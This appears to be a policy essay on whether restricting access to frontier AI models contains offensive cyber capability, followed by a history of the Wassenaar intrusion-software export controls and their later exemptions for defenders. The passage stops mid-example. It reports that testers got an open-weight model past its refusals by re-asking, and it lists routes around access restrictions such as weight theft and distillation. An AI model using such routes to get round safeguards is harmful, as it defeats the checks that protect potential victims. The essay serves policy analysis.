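# Can restricting access to frontier AI models contain offensive cyber capability?

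## The case for restricting access, and what it assumes

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, the company gave it to some fifty organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix their products before anyone hostile had a similar tool (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

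Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Withholding it was an access restriction, meaning a rule or technical measure that limits who may use a model or what they may use it for. Developers and governments impose such restrictions to contain offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them, or carry an attack through a network. People disagree about whether this can work, partly because they use one word for several things.

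### Flaws, exploits and attacks

A vulnerability is a weakness "that could be exploited or triggered by a threat source", according to a definition from the US standards agency NIST that the security centre CERT reproduces. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice of a picture each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". It did not limit the number of slices, so in a file with 65,536 of them, one slice has the same number as the "no slice" marker. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbouring block, writes outside its own memory and crashes. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed this flaw for sixteen years.

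An exploit is code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into anything useful to an attacker. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that could be triggered remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities.

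An attacker needs to both find flaws and write exploits for them, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but when researchers asked it to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers ran this test without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so it measures only one stage of breaking into a browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name exploit writing as a primary reason for the April 2026 decision to limit Mythos Preview's release, and say they were most worried about the model's ability to go from a flaw to a complete chain of attack.

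Even with a working exploit, an intruder still has to find machines that have the flaw, deliver the exploit, and then move through the network towards whatever is worth stealing or breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network, with nobody defending it, to measure how well models can do this. The attack takes 32 steps across about twenty machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

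Time matters as much as skill. A patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. The danger continues after the developers publish a patch, because anyone can study it to see what it repairs and then attack machines whose owners have not installed it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls flaws at this stage N-days and the period of exposure the patch gap. Discovering a flaw therefore protects people only if someone reports it, someone writes a patch, and the owners of perhaps millions of machines install it. Installation can take months or years at hospitals and public utilities.

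### Weights, safeguards and substitutes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and users send requests to a service the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them.

Closed weights allow safeguards against misuse. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), monitor use, and ban accounts. Most of these safeguards are lost with open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that anyone who has the weights can often train refusals away. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's test tasks,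 the testers did not need to retrain it, because asking again was enough. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) observes that a developer who has released a model's weights can stop offering the download but cannot revoke the copies people already have.

That work also argued for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools and other models. In cybersecurity this is usually called uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a given model beyond what the best available substitute allows. Developers use this comparison in their own rules. Amazon, for example, sets its threshold for a dangerous model at uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", according to a table compiled by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

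Uplift can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, that would have been serious. If someone did the same today, the uplift would be zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

The best substitute is hard to identify because it depends on both the harness and the attacker. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks on its results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. A weaker model in a better harness might therefore do the work of a stronger one. As for the attacker, the thresholds in the Forum's table mostly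 concern help for people with little skill, or attacks that run without a human. The Forum notes that they generally do not cover what a skilled and well-funded group would gain.

### What "contain" can mean

Anthropic predicted in its announcement of Mythos Preview that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It did not claim that restricting access would contain those capabilities in the sense that attackers would never have them.

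A more modest aim is delay. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Just Security, an outside commentator broadly sympathetic to the plan, agrees that restricting release "only buys time".

Another possible aim is to deny the capability to particular actors while others keep using it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, which is much the same work that criminals do. Anthropic argues that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to the company for one of three levels of access. Export controls rest on a similar idea, but governments decide which actors to deny.

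A policy that cannot prevent something permanently can still delay it. Carlini and colleagues withheld the technical details of the flaws they had found, and promised to publish them no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. This gives the software's maintainers time to write a patch, and it works whenever the patch is ready before the details come out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sees the same structure in giving defenders a model before everyone else. The risk in withholding details of a bug is that somebody else finds it before the patch is ready, and the risk in withholding a model is that attackers get a comparable one.

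### The five premises

Supporters of restriction argue that attackers will soon have tools of this kind, so the people who can repair the world's software should get them first and use them to find its many old flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until something breaks), but they worry about the transition. Before Mythos Preview, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already proposed giving chosen defenders more capability than ordinary users get. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

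Taken apart, it rests on five premises.

1. The restricted model gives attackers something that substitutes do not. The comparison has to be with whatever outsiders can already get, so the Firefox result shows uplift only over Opus 4.6 in a similar harness. The answer may also differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear advance in writing exploits. It could not say how large the advance was in finding flaws, because the organisations with access had probably also begun spending much more on the search.

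2. The restriction keeps out those it targets. Commey lists the ways round: stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, using a comparable foreign model, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A state agency may have all of these open to it, a lone opportunist perhaps none.

3. Open-weight models take long enough to catch up. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defenders work, so no number of months settles the matter alone. Publication of the weights is also not quite the moment that counts, because somebody has to run them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a sceptical piece from April 2026, guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos would need on the order of a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day.

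4. Defenders use the interval to remove weaknesses. Finding them is not enough. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws within six months, relative to Chinese firms, but a disclosure is several steps short of a patch on somebody's machine. Interconnects asked how much people could clean up in a few months of private access, and what would never get fixed.

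5. What excluded defenders lose is smaller than what the restriction denies to attackers. Hospitals, small software projects and most foreign governments were outside the group that received Mythos Preview. The export controls on intrusion software that governments agreed in 2013 hindered defenders too, so this is a premise with a history.

Commey has put part of this argument into a mathematical model, which is useful mainly for showing how the premises depend on one another. In the model, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute by any route and before the developer opens the model to everyone. Commey assumes that each side has a constant chance per month of finishing. If the developer never opens the model, the probability that defenders finish first is then μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at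 which defenders deploy and λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes. If each side needs six months on average, that probability is 50%, but it drops to about 43% if the developer also plans a general release after six months. With no general release, defenders who deploy three times as fast as attackers find substitutes have a 75% chance of finishing first. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either rate and the model treats protection as a single event, when in practice it arrives one patch at a time.

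The same model bears on the fifth premise. Restriction leaves sophisticated attackers with better access than shut-out defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of such attackers would have a substitute after a year, against 50% of defenders. Immediate release would therefore newly equip the remaining 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders. This comparison favors release, but it leaves out opportunists, who have hardly any substitutes and would gain almost the full capability. Commey does not conclude that release is better. Whether it is depends on how much harm the opportunists would do, how much protection the extra defenders would install, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published model weights.

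### Which aim needs which premise

Preventing spread permanently is the most demanding aim. It requires that the model offer something substitutes do not (premise 1), that the restriction keep attackers out indefinitely (premise 2), and that open-weight models never catch up (an extreme form of premise 3). It does not require premise 4, because defenders who will never face the tool are in no hurry. Premise 5 becomes harder to satisfy, because the excluded defenders never gain access.

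The case for delay, as Anthropic and its supporters defend it, needs all five premises. Premise 4 is debatable, because an attack six months from now is a little better than an attack today even if nobody patches anything in between, and Commey's model gives later harm less weight. But the case for delay without patching is much weaker than the one Anthropic made for Project Glasswing, which was about getting the flaws fixed.

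Denying the capability to particular actors requires premises 1, 2 and 5, which have to be judged separately for each kind of actor. Premise 3 determines how long the denial lasts, at least against anyone with the skill and hardware to run an open-weight model. Premise 4 is not strictly necessary, because keeping a ransomware gang away from a tool for half a year is worth something even if its victims do nothing with the time. Premise 2 may fail for an intelligence service that can steal the weights or buy access through a front company, even if the same restriction stops the gang.

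## What the 2013 controls on intrusion software covered, and why they caught defenders

Export controls require anyone who sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad to get a government licence first. In December 2013, 41 states agreed to apply such controls to hacking tools built around what they called intrusion software. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, describes this as the first attempt by any multilateral export-control group to address offensive cyber tools. Wolf, who was then in charge of export controls at the US Department of Commerce, was explaining to Congress why his department had not yet put the agreement into effect. The governments wanted to keep spyware away from repressive regimes, but the text they agreed on also covered much of the daily work of people who defend computers.

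### How the controls came about

The 41 states were the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement from the mid-1990s. China and Israel are not members. The members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses, and they change both lists by consensus. The lists have no legal force until each government writes them into national law, and each government decides which exports to allow. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that members cannot review or veto each other's exports, unlike members of the Cold War body that preceded Wassenaar. The controls also apply only to transfers, according to Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, so a company may develop, own and use a listed item at home without a licence.

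The push to add spyware came after the Arab Spring revolutions of 2011, when archives of the fallen governments showed that Western companies had been selling them surveillance and censorship technology. The British and French governments then brought proposals to Wassenaar. This account comes from *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), which the computer scientist Collin Anderson signed with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. In December 2013, the members added systems that monitor the internet traffic of whole populations and items related to intrusion software. Several human rights organisations welcomed the decision, though some warned at the time that a loose reading of the intrusion entries could hurt security research.

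### The definition

The US government proposed to adopt the definition of intrusion software in the Federal Register notice *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which prints the definition and its notes. Software has to pass two tests to qualify, one about getting past security and one about what it does afterwards.

To meet the security test, software must be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that watch a network for intruders. Protective countermeasures make it safer to run code. The notes give three examples: data execution prevention, which stops a processor from treating stored data as instructions; address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory;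 and sandboxing, which limits the damage a program can do if someone takes it over.

The software must also extract or alter data on the device, change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the program carries out instructions from outside, or do both. A note excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines), copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment.

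By 2013 most operating systems had these countermeasures built in. To show that a memory flaw in an up-to-date program is dangerous, someone usually has to defeat at least one of them and then make the program run foreign instructions. An exploit that does this fits the definition. A file that only crashes a program, like the one for the FFmpeg flaw, would fall outside it, but such a file proves little about how serious the flaw is.

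The definition also misses some attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that an attacker can exploit many flaws, especially in websites, without making the target system run outside instructions. They also suggest that the wording about extracting data could cover firewalls and antivirus products. That seems to me a stretch, since the definition also requires software to be built to evade monitoring or defeat countermeasures, and a firewall is not.

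Neither test asks whether the owner of the machine has agreed to the intrusion.

### What needed a licence

The negotiators deliberately left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because, as Wolf explains, anyone with an infected computer could otherwise have become an illegal exporter by forwarding an email. They instead controlled equipment (entry 4.A.5) and software (entry 4.D.4) specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled technology for developing intrusion software (entry 4.E.1.c). In export law, "technology" means know-how, such as technical documents and advice.

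People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not to stop researchers sharing exploits or rootkits (software that hides its presence on a machine). An exploit may be a few lines of code, while a surveillance system needs a lot of supporting software and staff, so a control on the supporting software might have been expected to leave researchers alone. The Just Security article accepted that this was the intent but doubted that the wording achieved it, asking whether the code that installs a rootkit is a separate tool or part of the rootkit.

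The entry on technology causes more trouble because it brings back much of what the negotiators had left out. The knowledge of how to write an exploit may need a licence, even though the exploit itself does not. Wolf says this entry worried his department most.

Wassenaar's controls do not apply to software and technology in the public domain, or to most software on general sale. The public-domain exemption means that a researcher needs no licence to publish a working exploit for everyone, including criminals, but may need one to send it in confidence, with an explanation of how it works, to the only company able to repair the flaw.

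### Four cases

The negotiators had commercial spyware suites in mind, and the entries fit them well. The program on the victim's phone hides from security software and copies messages, so it counts as intrusion software, which is not itself controlled. The console a police agency uses to run it was made to operate and communicate with intrusion software, so the seller needs a licence under 4.D.4. Wolf names products from Hacking Team and FinFisher as intended targets.

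A penetration-testing framework, such as Metasploit, CANVAS or CORE Impact, is a toolkit for breaking into systems with their owners' consent. It prepares exploits, delivers them and communicates with whatever they have installed, so 4.D.4 describes it about as well as it describes the spyware console. A framework in the public domain falls under the general exemption, and a commercial one may be exempt if it is on general sale. A firm that sells only to vetted security professionals, to keep its product away from criminals, has a weaker claim to either exemption.

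The third case is a researcher who sends a foreign software company a working proof of concept, an exploit that demonstrates a flaw. Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a real example to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2016. The researcher was in Poland and his parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. Mulholland counted four cross-border licences: Poland to the Netherlands, Poland to the United States, the Netherlands to the United States, and the United States to Canada. He said VMware would also have needed several inside the United States "just to share information across cubical walls", because the American rule on deemed exports treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as exporting it.

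His count is probably too high. American officials maintained that neither a proof of concept nor information about a flaw and its causes was controlled. They did mean to control the know-how for turning a flaw into an exploit that reliably defeats countermeasures and extracts information. But defenders need this know-how too. When the Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library became public in 2014, nobody was sure whether attackers could use it to steal servers' private keys. Companies and researchers worked together on more reliable exploits to find out. Anderson notes that the public-domain exemption would have covered this effort, but that similar work often happens in private. He also doubts that one can release proofs of concept and still control exploit techniques, since a competent reader can work out the technique from the code.

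An incident team sharing malware across borders has a similar problem. The team can send the sample freely, because the controls don't cover intrusion software itself. If the team has also recovered the program the attackers used to control the malware, that program falls under 4.D.4. A written analysis of how the malware evades detection might count as technology for developing intrusion software, even though its purpose is to help others detect the malware. Some commenters on the American proposal feared that even tools for cleaning infected machines would need licences, because these tools communicate with the malware to remove it.

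### Why the wording could not separate them

The software does much the same thing in all four cases. The cases differ in whether the owner of the target machine has agreed, who receives the tool, and what that person will do with it, and none of this is visible in the code. Anderson had unusually good evidence for this because Hacking Team's internal emails, leaked in July 2015, included correspondence with brokers who sold exploits to the company. The technical material the brokers sent was substantially the same as what a researcher puts in an ordinary vulnerability report, but the buyer and the contract were different.

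Even the exclusions failed for this reason. Debuggers do not count as intrusion software, but the entries control tools for *generating* intrusion software, not the software itself. A debugger can be such a tool, and the makers of one advertised it as a "powerful new way to write exploits". As Anderson points out, the exclusion does not exempt a debugger that falls under 4.D.4.

A technical definition can work when it lists functions that only one kind of product has. The 2013 entry on internet surveillance systems covers only equipment that performs every function it lists: analysing and indexing traffic on a national-scale network, searching it by personal identifiers such as email addresses, and mapping the relationships between people. Few defenders need to map the social contacts of a country's internet users, though most need to know how to get past a sandbox. Ruohonen and Kimppa consider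 the entry's scope relatively narrow, and Korzak reports that it was widely accepted.

Anderson and his co-signatories therefore wanted the technology entry to apply only to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes. For the remaining products, they wanted officials to examine the seller's marketing, customers and after-sale support, since spyware companies advertise to police forces in language that a maker of testing tools would not use. They admitted that a rule against government users could block reports to national incident-response teams, many of which are government bodies, and that some of those teams may have to pass what they learn to intelligence agencies.

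### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). On 20 May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, published a draft and gave the public two months to comment. Normally it would have issued a final rule straight away. Wolf says officials had begun to fear that the controls would damage private and government cyber defence. BIS conceded in the draft that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS".

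The draft in the Federal Register required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS also removed the usual exception for mass-market software, which the Wassenaar text would have allowed. It said the controls covered penetration-testing products, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It promised to favour applications for exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to business partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account, and it expected to issue broad licences to some kinds of user.

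Products that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" faced a presumption of denial. Applicants had to explain how their product ruled out these capabilities, and BIS could demand the relevant source code. But BIS defined neither term, and specialists disagree about both. For example, some call any unpublished flaw a zero-day, while others use the word for any flaw without a patch. A testing framework that accepts new modules can also hardly avoid supporting zero-day exploits, because researchers often disclose a new flaw by releasing a module for such a framework.

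BIS received 264 comments from technology companies, security firms, researchers and civil-liberties groups, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Security firms including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against the draft. Some commenters thought no version of the Wassenaar text could work. Others, including Anderson's group, supported the aim and asked for a narrower rule.

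Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, set out the company's objections in a blog post. They wrote that Google would have to request "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, code reviews and even some conversations between staff in different countries. They did not show how they reached this figure. They asked that nobody ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it, and that a global company be able to share information with its own engineers wherever they are.

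Cheri McGuire, representing the security software company Symantec, told the House hearing that the company held fewer than a dozen such licences and would need at least 1,000. She said an application took six months to prepare on average. BIS had estimated 58 minutes, but that seems to cover only filling in the form. A company first has to work out what its product contains and which entry applies.

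BIS gave up the draft soon after the comment period ended, and press reports and company witnesses called this a withdrawal. Officially, the matter was still open. In January 2016 Wolf said that his department was still considering the comments and was certain only that it would not adopt the rule as proposed.

### What the controls changed in practice

The American draft rule never took effect, so the licence counts from Google and Symantec are predictions, as are the three scenarios that Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft presented at the House hearing. In one scenario, an American company could not investigate an intrusion at a German infrastructure provider until it had a licence, and the attacker stayed on the network for weeks. In another, a researcher at a small American firm had to wait before sharing a malware analysis with an American software company. Sharing it would require a licence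 only if some of the recipients were foreign nationals or worked abroad, which is probably true of some staff at a large software company. The scenarios help explain the draft's text, but they do not show that anyone was harmed.

The best-documented change in behaviour is Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones in front of an audience. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw they demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the manufacturer. In 2015 it declined to run the November contest in Tokyo, citing "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" (quoted in SC Media, *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*). Jewel Timpe, a research manager at HP, told the security news site Threatpost that the company had found no quick and easy way to make the transfers legally. In *PacSec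 (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, a message to a security mailing list, the organiser called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015).

This is good evidence because HP itself named the controls as the reason for its decision, but it shows less about the size of the damage. HP called it a business and legal-risk decision, and there is no sign that Japan had refused it a licence. Ruiu said the contest would go ahead and looked for other sponsors. He also said HP had spent a million dollars on legal advice about Wassenaar, which Timpe would not confirm. HP had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to return the next year, and both Ruiu and Timpe found Canada's version of the rules much clearer than Japan's. Some of the harm therefore came from how Japan had applied the text. The Zero Day Initiative returned to Tokyo in November 2017 with more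 than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). Wassenaar's members did not agree on exemptions for defenders until that December, so the exemptions cannot have made the return possible.

In early 2015, the Vancouver contest's organisers told entrants that exploits were "export controlled items" and that they should consult a lawyer, according to an email described in Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The controls had thus added a legal step for researchers, but nobody seems to have counted how many stayed away because of it.

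The case of the British student is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University, wrote his dissertation on getting round EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes software flaws harder to exploit. He wrote three exploits, one of which defeated all of the tool's protections, and left them out of the published version. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) attributes the omission to export law in its headline, but the article reports that the university's ethics board would not let him publish the exploits in case somebody used them to attack a company. Export law would have allowed publication, but it seemed to prohibit sending the exploits privately to researchers outside the United Kingdom, some of whom knew EMET well and could have helped him.

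Willcox told Threatpost that the controls were only part of the reason, and that the university might have made the same decision even with clearer guidance. When he asked the British customs authority what he was allowed to do, it referred him to another department. He planned to offer the code to security consultancies in Britain. So the controls stopped one researcher from consulting foreign experts because he was unsure what the law allowed, while the ethics board kept the exploits from the public.

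McGuire also told the House hearing that Symantec was holding up a product it had released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. She had direct knowledge of this, though she did not name the product or the country. She added that other American companies were pulling back from international research on their lawyers' advice, but she knew this only second-hand.

These are only a handful of cases in about two years, and some officials thought the small number was significant. Testifying for the State Department, Van Diepen (2016) conceded in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen* that the American draft had "missed the mark", but noted that most other members had applied the controls for over a year "without apparent controversy". Anderson's group had noted that BIS, by removing the exception for mass-market software, went further than Wassenaar required or other countries had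 gone. Part of the alarm was therefore about an American addition.

VMware's own figures give this view some support. Mulholland said that more than half of the flaws reported to the company in 2015 came from people in Wassenaar countries, and that in most cases the researcher would have needed a licence. He warned that these reports could stop. But they were still arriving even though many of those countries had already adopted the controls. Either the authorities there read the text more narrowly than VMware did, or researchers were ignoring it.

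The absence of controversy is weak evidence that the controls did no harm. Japan was one of the countries that had already applied them, and HP had pulled out of the Tokyo contest four months before Van Diepen spoke. Researchers who decide not to report a flaw leave no record, and neither do those who report one without knowing that the law might require a licence. Licensing statistics could answer part of the question, but in 2025 Korzak was still calling for governments to collect and publish data on applications, approvals and denials. The evidence suggests that the controls delayed or diverted some defensive work, mostly because people could not tell what was legal, but nobody knows how much work was affected.

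The companies at the hearing asked the government to renegotiate the Wassenaar text itself, because they thought a better American rule would not be enough. A researcher in Poland reporting a flaw to a company in California would still be subject to Polish law. Ann Ganzer, who directed the State Department's office for conventional arms threat reduction, seemed to agree that the text was at fault. She told the hearing that with what she knew now, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

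## The exemptions added for defenders between 2017 and 2022

In March 2016 the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls at that year's Wassenaar meetings (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The other members kept the controls but agreed to narrow them and to exempt two kinds of defensive work. The United States then took four more years to bring the revised controls into force domestically.

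### Who negotiated the repair

The American delegation brought in two technical experts from outside government. One was Iain Mulholland, who had told Congress about VMware's four cross-border licences. The other was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a specialist in how researchers report flaws. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that they attended the expert meetings from June 2016.

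Hinck seems too harsh in describing the first round, which ended in December 2016, as a failure. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that round lists new opening words for the two entries on intrusion tools. The only change to those entries in its *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the next round is a note added to the software entry. The narrower wording that American officials credit to 2017 therefore probably dates from 2016. Industry wanted further changes, and in April 2017 BSA (2017), a software trade association, joined a coalition of security companies in asking for controls that "reach only their intended targets".

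Wassenaar members agreed on the exemptions in December 2017. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said that 90 percent of the work was negotiating definitions, since countries disagreed even on whether "technology" includes software. The delegates were also wary of exempting an item because of what its recipient will do with it. Export-control specialists call this end-use decontrol, and Moussouris said they frown on it because they consider it too easy to get around.

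By her account, detailed technical examples persuaded them. One was WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware around the world in 2017. Responders in many countries had to exchange the kinds of tools and analysis that the 2013 text covered, and she argued that such incidents would overwhelm any licensing system.

### What changed in the text

The 2013 entries covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) instead covers "generation, command and control, or delivery". Dropping "communication with" helps the makers of clean-up tools, which exchange signals with malware to remove it but do not direct an attack. It does little for the makers of penetration-testing frameworks, because these frameworks deliver exploits and command whatever the exploits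 install.

An automatic updater sends code to somebody else's machine and changes how a program there runs, which is close to delivering intrusion software. A new note exempts an updater if it works only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and if the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a tool for controlling it. Under the 2013 definition, the owner's consent had made no difference, so this was a change of approach, though only for updates.

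The most important change concerns technology, the know-how that had worried American officials most. Another note exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on know-how for developing intrusion software and on know-how for developing, producing or using the tools. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) prints both definitions:

- Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
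- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for remedying it.

Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, and neither mentions how the information could be misused. A further note preserves each government's right to check that exporters who rely on the exemption are complying.

The new text addresses the complaint Mulholland had brought to Congress. If their governments have adopted it, the researcher in Poland can explain his exploit to VMware without a licence, and everyone else working on the patch can share the details without one too.

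The exemption helps incident response teams less. Their written analysis of the malware is exempt, but the attackers' control program still falls under the separate entry on software, so sending it abroad may require a licence, even though sharing such programs was one of the main reasons practitioners gave for wanting the change. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the change partly for that reason, noting that many participants in botnet takedowns are individuals or small companies with no capacity for export paperwork. Some countries have addressed the gap themselves; the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025), for instance, defines incident response as exchanging information "or 'software'".

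The members did not change the definition of intrusion software, although Ruohonen and Kimppa report that the United States had wanted to drop the concept entirely. Bill Wright of Symantec told CyberScoop that the amendments addressed "some of the most egregious impacts" but that the real trouble was the definition's "vast over-breadth". Moussouris, who had helped write the amendments, thought they solved "a huge chunk of the problems".

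### License Exception ACE

BIS, whose 2015 draft had caused the uproar, published an interim final rule in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay of about six weeks, and BIS revised it that May. BIS received 12 comments, far fewer than in 2015.

BIS copied the Wassenaar exemptions and added one of its own, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), in section 740.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on dual-use exports. Under a licence exception, an item stays on the control list, but an exporter who meets the conditions can send it without applying for a licence. The 2015 draft had offered almost no such exceptions.

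The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, amounts to a series of questions.

1. What is the item? Published software and technology fall outside the regulations. Exploits are not "cybersecurity items", because intrusion software itself remains uncontrolled. Technology sent for vulnerability disclosure or incident response is exempt too, whoever receives it. The items that remain are mainly tools for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, the know-how behind them, and the internet surveillance systems added in 2013.

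2. Where is it going? ACE is unavailable for a few embargoed destinations, which in 2022 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

3. Is the recipient a government? ACE does not cover government recipients from Country Group D, a set of lists of countries that raise American concerns about security or weapons proliferation. This applies even when the purpose is to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. There are two narrow openings for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which also appear on a friendlier list. Their national incident-response teams can receive cybersecurity items for defensive work and investigations, and their police and courts can receive digital traces of certain attacks for use as evidence.

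4. If the recipient is private, what is the purpose? Private recipients in most countries qualify without having to show a purpose. In two parts of Group D, those for national-security concerns and arms embargoes, ACE covers them only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if they belong to a favoured class. For intrusion tools, that class consists of subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions.

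5. What does the exporter know? ACE is void if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". This condition applies in friendly countries too.

If an export fails one of these tests, the exporter can still apply for a licence or look for another exception, such as the one for professionals who travel with their tools on a laptop.

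ACE also allows most of what Google asked for in 2015. American companies can share controlled items with their own staff in any country not under embargo. They also rarely need a licence to share them with foreign colleagues inside the United States, because ACE covers deemed exports except those to nationals of embargoed countries and to people acting for Group D governments.

### Two exports to the same country

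Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a private Chinese company. China is in the restricted parts of Group D. The researcher wants to send the company a description of the flaw, a working exploit, and an explanation of how the exploit defeats the router's defences.

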